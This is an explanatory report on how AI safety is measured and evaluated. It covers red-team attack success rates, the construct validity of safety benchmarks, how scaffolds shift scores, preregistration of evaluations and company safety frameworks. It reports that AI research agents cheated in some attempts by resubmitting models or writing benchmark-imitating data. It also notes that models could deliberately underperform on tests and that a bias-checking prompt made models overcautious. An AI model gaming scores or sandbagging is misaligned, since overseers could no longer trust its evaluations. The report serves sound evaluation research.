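When a system fails, testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a human or software judge counts as successful. Companies use these rates to claim that a new model is safer than an old one or that a safeguard has worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, argues that such comparisons are often unsound because the rates may measure different things.

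The main problem is how failures are counted. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to some request. If testers ask once, the system will probably pass. If they collect 392 replies and count the request as a failure when any one is harmful, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. These scores were not comparable, because the researchers had picked the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request for the first method but had drawn only one reply for the second.

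Judges can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from the same paper, two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly but makes a different mix of mistakes. For one system, it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the true rates are the same.

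Sometimes the requests used in a red-team test aren't harmful. One study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Testers who count carefully also need a large enough sample. Kaur calculates that they would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. Careful counting and sample size matter a great deal if a regulator compares two companies' percentages, but not much to a team that only wants to find faults and fix them.

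### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The results of a red team that defeats nearly every system it tests can be almost useless for deciding which systems are safe. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical red teams that both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems. The first succeeds against only 10% of acceptable systems, so if it fails to break a system, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The second succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, so its failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15 and reduces the odds by only a third, and even five independent failures by the second team would reduce them less than one failure by the first.

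The attack success rate against unsafe systems can't distinguish these teams, because it is 90% for both. Evaluators also need to know how often each team succeeds against acceptable systems. They can estimate both rates by running the same test on a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and on a model they have other grounds to consider acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. An acceptable model is harder to find, because the test is supposed to establish whether a model is safe.

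A more discriminating test also needs fewer trials. One campaign by the first team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts testing for a harm that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000. Certifying against rare harms is therefore more feasible than the prompt counts suggest, if someone has measured how well the team discriminates. Kaur's percentages for the two teams are illustrative, not estimates for real teams.

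A harmful reply is also only a proxy for harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-team exercises end once harmful content appears, and rarely compare it with what the same person could have done using a search engine. The paper proposes experiments in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others with ordinary tools. The result is the AI group's performance divided by the other group's, so a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the AI. For ethical reasons, researchers would have to use safe stand-in tasks, and success at those may not predict success at the real tasks.

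### What a mandate would have to specify before testing

A rule that requires "adversarial testing" lets the company make nearly all of these choices itself, possibly after seeing the results. A regulator could write down the main ones in a page. The example below is for a moderately serious harm, and its numbers are illustrative.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and system | Usable help with payment fraud, from the version that the public will get, with its safeguards on |
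| Trials | One reply to each of 17,000 varied requests, drawn at random from real attempts at misuse and kept from the developer |
| Scoring | A software judge applies a written definition, and people check a random sample of its verdicts for each system |
| Controls | The same test on one model known to give such help and one believed not to |
| Threshold | No more than ten harmful replies, which puts the 95% upper bound just below 0.1% |
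| Decision rule | Release after a pass; after a failure, change the system and test it once more on new requests; after a second failure, no release without the regulator's consent |

A regulator could get the same upper bound from about 3,000 requests by allowing no failures, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would then fail the test 78% of the time. With ten failures allowed in 17,000 requests, the same system would fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator has to decide whether failing fewer such systems is worth almost six times as many requests.

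The limit on retesting matters for a similar reason. A system exactly at the 0.1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company could retest the same system unchanged, the chance of at least one pass would reach about 50% after 14 attempts. Preregistering every test would make such repetition visible.

For the rarest and worst harms, it may not be practical to test enough prompts to rule them out. Kaur recommends that companies say so openly and name the other evidence they rely on. A mandate could require this statement before testing begins, so that nobody can later present a clean result as proof that there is no danger.

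## A safety benchmark study registered before its data were collected

A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that turns a model's replies into a number. AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests, is one example. Companies publish such scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new training method works. Even with enough trials to catch a rare harm, a benchmark can supply the measurement in a success criterion only if it has *construct validity*, meaning that the score measures the property it is named after.

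### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means the safety ranking is the reverse of the capability ranking.

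| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, when the passage contains the answer | Social bias | 77% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31% |
| BBQ, when the passage doesn't contain the answer | Social bias | −37% |
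| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore no more distinct from general ability than one capability test is from another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. A company could report a better TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

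A more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for its users. But if the score would have risen without the safety measure, the increase isn't evidence that the measure worked. A low correlation with capability doesn't establish that a benchmark is valid either, since a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have one.

Sometimes the scoring formula causes the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts, and lower is better:

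(accuracy − stated confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a cautious model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time gets a much better score of 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on calibration, the first term in each sum, had a 20.1% correlation.

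Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report how scores on them correlate with capability. In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that an earlier team got considerably different results when it asked models the same safety questions with and without answer options.

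### Six models, four benchmarks and a margin of two points

David Gringras, a doctor then studying public health at Harvard, wanted to know whether benchmark scores still hold once a model is part of a larger product. Benchmarks usually test a model by sending it one question and scoring the reply. Real products often add a *scaffold*, software wrapped around the model that decides what text it receives, how many times to call it and how to combine the results. Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds:

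- **ReAct** lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Multi-agent** has the same model criticise its own draft under different instructions, including a check for bias, and then allows one revision.
- **Map-reduce** splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call that receives nothing else, and has a final call combine the answers.

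He ran six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a set that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. This produced 62,808 responses, of which he analysed 60,112. Most of those he excluded were 2,000 sycophancy responses from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

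Before collecting the data, Gringras registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and statistical analysis on the Open Science Framework. He also registered a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction, which he considered the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. A matching rule scored the multiple-choice answers. Another language model judged the responses to the refusal benchmark, which were 19% of the total, after Gringras removed any text that revealed which scaffold or model had produced them.

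Direct questions produced safe answers 75.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added or subtracted. An asterisk means the whole 90% confidence interval was inside the margin.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
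| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

The combined results for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds were each statistically significant but within the margin. A study with 60,000 responses can detect differences too small to matter. Without a margin, Gringras could have reported that two more scaffolds "significantly reduce safety".

The multi-agent scaffold met the margin only because gains elsewhere offset a large loss on BBQ. Only four of the 12 individual comparisons were within the margin. Under map-reduce, the average across models for resisting sycophancy hardly changed, because Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. Gringras puts the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, and concludes that nobody should base a release decision on such a score.

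The loss on BBQ also shows that a bias benchmark can measure faults other than bias. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose passage didn't contain the answer, where the unbiased reply is "unknown", but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage did. The most likely explanation is that a model told to look for bias became too cautious to give an answer stated in the passage, which is a real fault but one that few people would call bias. In a follow-up, strong instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" replies from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions whose passage contained the answer.

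### The same questions without the answer options

Map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. Gringras traced 150 runs and found lettered options in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. So the workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to the options.

He tested this by adding the options to every worker's instructions. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 once the workers had the options. Adding the options recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

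So much of the 7.3-point fall probably came from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will get the lower scores. But people seldom send a chatbot a list of lettered options, so the fall is a poor measure of what they would experience.

Gringras then asked five of the models 220 questions in both formats, with no splitting.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
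|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed which model looked safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, Opus led with 75% against 60%. A regulator who set a pass mark of 50% would have failed Opus on the multiple-choice version but passed it on the open-ended one.

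These gaps don't show that the models behaved more safely when they answered freely. A matching rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for some of the difference. Gringras looked for signs of leniency and found none, but nobody has rescored the answers by hand. Some samples were also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA.

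### What the public plan exposed

The sycophancy questions that Gringras originally registered didn't test sycophancy. They came from a collection on models' self-awareness and asked, for example, whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). A model can't flatter anyone by answering a factual question like that. Gringras noticed the mistake, registered an addendum with 500 new questions in which a user expresses an opinion, and kept the old ones as a control with no safety content.

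Registration didn't prevent the mistake, because a researcher can register a plan that uses the wrong test. But it did make the replacement public. Without a registered plan, Gringras could have dropped the old questions silently, and readers would have had no way to tell a correction from outcome switching.

The disclosure could still be better. The paper describes the replacement in its text but omits it from its table of departures from the plan, and it does not date the addendum. The date matters because Gringras had already collected responses to the old questions, and a reader would want to know whether he had looked at those results before choosing new questions.

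The table does list other changes. Gringras added a sixth model, replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one, and, because of a configuration error, gave every scaffold a shorter reply limit than he had registered. He had predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy, and it did on the replacement questions. The data didn't support his predictions for the other three benchmarks, which were that scaffolds in general would produce more "unknown" answers on BBQ, that the multi-agent scaffold would refuse too many harmless requests, and that TruthfulQA scores would stay the same.

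Only the main comparison of scaffolds is *confirmatory*, meaning that it tests hypotheses fixed in advance. The format experiment is exploratory because Gringras thought of it only after seeing the main results, though he settled its design before collecting its data. An earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, described the format finding as confirmed by a separately preregistered experiment, but the October 2026 version of the paper withdraws that description. The follow-up on bias instructions had its own registered plan, which called for new questions. Gringras reused old ones and skipped the registered tests, so he presents those results as descriptive only.

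The registered plan mattered most for scoring. Gringras had committed to using a language model to judge refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for keywords. He later went back to the registered method and compared the two on five exploratory findings. The keyword program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them:

- It showed a 28.6-point collapse in agreement, where the judge found no change.
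- It showed DeepSeek's model getting 14.2 points worse on borderline requests, where the judge found it 3.6 points better.
- It found leaked information in 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate calls, compared with the judge's 4.4%.
- It divided the models into three distinct types of safety behaviour, a distinction that the judge supported only for clear-cut requests.

Any of these could have been reported as a headline result. The main finding about map-reduce was much more robust. Gringras reran the analysis in 18 ways, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and the scaffold lowered the odds of a safe answer every time.

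No plan would have caught one of the other errors. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, a program looking for a lettered answer mistook the word "I" for option I. This widened the gap between two products to 48 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw replies, and fixing it shrank the gap to 15 points.

Gringras acknowledges the study's limits. He built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. When Opus's results are excluded, the map-reduce fall shrinks to 5.6 points and the two small effects are no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. The scaffolds were basic versions without web search or memory, and none of the benchmarks covers catastrophic risks such as help with weapons. He wants another team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

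### Ten benchmark suites as targets

Nobody was deliberately trying to raise these scores during the study. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to raise scores of this kind. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

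For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and the system froze the paper until the result was in. This is close to preregistration, except that the agent made no prediction.

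The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This rule prevents an agent from making the model useless, which is the simplest way to game a safety score.

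The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how someone measures its success) of the gap. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from a set of attempts, typically 150 or more.

The gains mostly held on tests the agents hadn't optimised for. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, so the fairest test is Petri, which they didn't use to choose anything. Petri is an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times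 larger.

When the agents optimised only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. Goodhart's law would predict this result, which suggests that a company should expect less from a single safety metric than from several different metrics and a hidden test.

The hidden tests were fairly close to the targets. The researchers chose tests that involve the same kind of failure in a new setting, and for power seeking they held back some games from a benchmark the agents were already using. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure may do nothing about a model that lies because someone told it to. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Finally, agents can't optimise against a failure that has no benchmark.

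The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the 39 became a reported result, although one lucky resubmission reached the top three. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

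In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model than itself. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. However, the agent was optimising for the score on the Petri audit, which had been the most independent test of the small models.

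## Proposals to register AI evaluations in advance

Gringras registered his benchmark study voluntarily. Several groups now want registration, or something close to it, to become a normal part of testing AI systems. Their proposals differ in how much an evaluator must specify in advance, who keeps the record, and what happens when the evaluator departs from the plan.

### From a stated purpose to a registered plan

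Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, set out a full procedure, which they think will be most useful to small and medium-sized teams with no established way of testing. It has six phases:

1. **Goals.** The team writes down why it is testing, what will count as success, and how precise its estimates need to be.
2. **Design.** It compares the available test methods, justifies its choice and decides how to analyse the data.
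3. **Plan.** It draws up a timetable, asks colleagues to comment, and files everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, fixes and documents any problems, and then runs the full test.
5. **Analysis.** It takes a first look at the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks anything odd.
6. **Conclusions.** It interprets the results, decides what to do next, and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

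The protocol has two gaps. In phase six, the team decides whether to deploy the system after seeing the results, so it can follow every step without writing a decision rule. The team can also adjust its analysis in phase five, after its first look at the data. It has to disclose the change, but registration is supposed to limit this kind of freedom.

Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents requires more detail. Researchers must record the model's exact version, the full text of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, and how they will handle refusals. If another model scores the answers, they must record its version and instructions too. They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

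The two proposals treat pilots differently. Carro and colleagues put the pilot after registration, so any change it leads to is recorded. Vaccaro lets researchers experiment before registering but requires them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. A researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the one that gave the expected answer.

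### What governments and auditors would fix

Government guidance is looser. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released a draft guide, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and reporting results. The guide compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST had not issued a final version by early December. It has meanwhile opened comments on a second draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

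In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on the January draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network told evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. It also said that evaluators who refine their prompts or scoring along the way should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without stating what score would be good enough.

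The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Under these principles, the developer first states the requirement that its safeguards must meet. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement. This is closer to a success criterion than anything in the network's guidance, although a developer could set itself an easy requirement.

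In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of checking a company against criteria it selected. They also recommend registering the evaluation protocol before anyone knows the results, though auditors could still adjust the scope as problems emerge. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically once a key assumption stopped being true.

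Other researchers have focused on what evaluators publish after testing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined the advice in 52 papers on evaluation into one reporting framework, which includes registering the design of a test. Their public database has a field for a link to the registration. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer states which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. The developer also states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

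| Proposal | What the evaluator fixes | When | Who holds the record | After a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Success criteria, method and analysis | Before collecting data | A time-stamped repository | The final report explains it |
| Vaccaro | Hypotheses, model version, prompts, settings and statistical tests | Before collecting data | A public registry | Researchers disclose and justify it |
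| The international network | The purpose and a definition of what the test measures | Before developing or running the test | The evaluator, who refers to it in the report | The evaluator documents each change and its effect |
| UK AI Security Institute | The requirement that safeguards must meet | Before gathering evidence | The developer | The developer has to justify that the evidence is still sufficient |
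| Brundage and colleagues | The auditors' protocol and criteria | Before anyone knows the results | The auditor | Findings lapse if key assumptions fail |

None of these consequences is severe. An evaluator who abandons the plan has to explain why, but the explanation matters only if somebody reads it. This is a weakness, because Bennett's team often found sports science papers that didn't match their registrations.

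### Sealing a plan with a hash

An evaluator may want to prove that a plan was written before an evaluation without publishing the plan. A *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, makes this possible. A common version, SHA-256, always produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, and even a tiny edit to the file changes it completely. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint alone, or to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

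The evaluator writes the plan in a file, computes its hash and sends only the hash to an independent service, which signs it with the date. After the test, the evaluator publishes the file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and check that it matches the one the service signed. If someone has lowered the pass mark from 85% to 80% since then, the hashes won't match.

The file should also contain a long random string. If it contained only "pass mark: 85%", a rival could quickly hash all 101 whole-number pass marks and see which one matched.

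A timestamp on an evaluation plan proves that the plan existed by that date, but not that the test was run later. An evaluator could run the test, write a plan to suit the result, have the plan timestamped and then announce the test. To rule this out, either someone else has to run the test or it has to use questions written after the date of the timestamp.

A hash also doesn't prove that the evaluator filed only one plan. Suppose a company files hashes of 31 plans, with pass marks of 60%, 61% and so on up to 90%. The model scores 85%, and the company reveals the plan that required 85%. Nobody can read the other 30 plans from their hashes, so the company can keep them secret. An evaluator could also file 20 plans, each naming a different outcome, and reveal only one that succeeded by luck. A registry can prevent this by recording who filed each hash and requiring every plan to become public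 eventually. More simply, a regulator could accept only one plan per model.

A hash doesn't show that the plan was good. Gringras's first sycophancy questions, for example, would have produced a valid hash. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed a separate check for this. Developers would list the assumptions behind an evaluation, justify each one and submit the list to outside experts. One assumption is that a model which fails a safe stand-in task would also fail the dangerous task it represents. Another is that the testers have got the model's best performance. If the justifications were inadequate, regulation could require development to stop. Barnett and Thiergart thought many of these assumptions couldn't be justified in 2024, so their rule might have stopped a good deal of development. But a regulator could adopt the list and the expert review without the automatic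 halt.

### Cost and the value of exploration

Planning takes time, and a strict plan can force researchers to report an analysis they now think is poor. Some economists see little point in accepting these drawbacks when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because a researcher can run hundreds of versions and report only one. Reviews of published research are also almost free to redo, yet registries for them are now widely endorsed.

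Publishing the code would not be enough, because it lets others rerun only the version of the experiment that the researcher kept. Readers would have to find the abandoned versions themselves, and few reviewers have the time or money to try.

In the forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, the researcher Aaron Scher considered a registry with a linked journal that would promise to publish the results whatever they were. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of negative results. But Scher concluded that the registry probably wasn't a good idea. A failed experiment provides almost no evidence if it was run badly, so competent people would have to review the entries, and their time may be better spent on other work. Most of the field would also have to take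 part. He preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

Registration is most burdensome for everyday research. A developer who runs dozens of quick tests a day can't write a plan for each, and nobody outside the company relies on the results. The burden is smaller for tests that a company cites as a reason to release a model. Companies run far fewer of these, and a day or two of planning is a small part of the work.

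Registration could also discourage people from following up surprises. Vaccaro answers that they can still report surprises as exploratory findings. This works less well for tests of dangerous abilities, where exploration is part of the measurement. To find the most a model can do, testers have to keep improving their prompts, and a prompt fixed in advance may make the model look weaker than it is. They could instead register how much time they will spend improving prompts, use one set of questions for that work, and keep a second set for the final score.

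### Changing models, secret tests and leaked plans

A company may update its model after researchers plan a test but before they run it. Vaccaro asks researchers to record the model's version and the date they accessed it, and to archive every input and output, because a model can change even when its name doesn't. These records show what they tested, but not whether the result applies to the next version. A plan can address this by listing the changes that would require a new test, much as Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire.

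Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full plan for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon might itself help someone build one. Scher points out that researchers who register a study could be committed to publishing a dangerous result, and that withholding it would also be informative. Leaving such work out of the registry might create conspicuous gaps that show a novice where to look, though he suspects this argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

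McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which adds its own statement to the report. The same third party could hold the plan. This is better than a hash alone, because the third party can read the plan and will notice if a developer files more than one.

A published plan can also end up in a model's training data. If it includes the test questions, the model may learn the answers, so the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has begun to do this on a larger scale. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the agency would grade models on data that only it holds. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program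 to Benchmark Performance*.

Evaluators can hide the test questions and still reveal the threshold for a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model may deliberately underperform in a test. With access to the threshold, it could calculate how low to score. A sealed plan helps because the evaluator can keep the threshold secret until the results are in.

### How many evaluators register

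Adoption seems to be very low. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to 635 benchmarks and found a registration link for none of them, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. They fill most of the cards automatically from existing databases and deliberately leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, so the registration field may be empty because no source supplies it. Researchers also usually register a particular study rather than the benchmark it uses. Gringras's registration, for example, covers his own experiment, so one wouldn't expect to find it in the entry for TruthfulQA.

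Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six cases, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. These examples show how to use the protocol, but they aren't evidence that anyone else has adopted it.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%. Some developers may have published their settings outside the database. But evaluators who don't report a setting after the test are unlikely to have registered it beforehand.

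## Company safety frameworks with thresholds set in advance

AI developers rarely register their tests, but the largest have published thresholds for acting on the results. These thresholds appear in *safety frameworks*, which are standing policies on catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone make biological weapons. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve companies have published one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

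### One criterion for the model and another for the framework

Most frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have filters that block such help and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. A company can agree to this while the danger is still hypothetical and the commitment places no burden on it.

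An if-then commitment sets a success criterion for releasing a model, which the company applies by testing the model and checking its safeguards. It doesn't include a criterion for judging the framework itself. For that, someone would have to show that the risk of catastrophe is lower than it would have been without a framework.

A company can meet either of these criteria without the other, though people easily confuse them. It could follow its rules for every model and still not reduce risk, because it set the thresholds too high or because a competitor released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. It could also break its rules occasionally and still reduce risk a good deal, if the rules led it to build safeguards it would otherwise have skipped.

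### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would be able to do. It promised to pause training if it couldn't get the required safeguards ready in time.

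A year later, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four lapses, which it lists in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). One set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it thought better, which resembles outcome switching, though the company disclosed the change. Finally, the policy called for tests with a safety buffer, to give warning well before a model reached a threshold. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer because it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques.

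Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably fair. But the last lapse shows that a company can write a precise criterion that it has no way to check.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The change may well have been realistic, and Anthropic published it with a marked-up copy, but it narrowed a safety requirement at about the time the company had to meet it.

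### Anthropic's verdict on its own theory of change

In February 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of whether its safety measure had worked, which few organisations in this report have done. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original theory of change in four parts and judged each one.

| What Anthropic hoped for | Its verdict in 2026 | What remains uncertain |
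|---|---|---|
| The policy would force the company to build safeguards | Worked: it built filters against chemical and biological misuse and activated ASL-3 | Whether it would have built them anyway |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and some laws now require frameworks | Whether they copied Anthropic or responded to the same pressures |
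| Reaching a threshold would persuade others that the risk was real | Mostly failed: the company often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one | Whether clearer evidence would have persuaded anyone |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards | Failed so far: government action has been slow | Whether any company policy could have changed this |

Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that two of its four hopes failed. However, the post gives no measure or threshold for any of the four, so Anthropic could decide afterwards how much imitation counted as success. The first two rows also describe outputs, and Anthropic does not estimate how much the filters and frameworks have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

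Such an estimate would be very hard to make. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological catastrophe, so there is no rate to compare before and after. But evaluators could measure some intermediate steps, such as how often skilled attackers get past the filters. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal of roughly this kind.

### Why the thresholds were hard to judge

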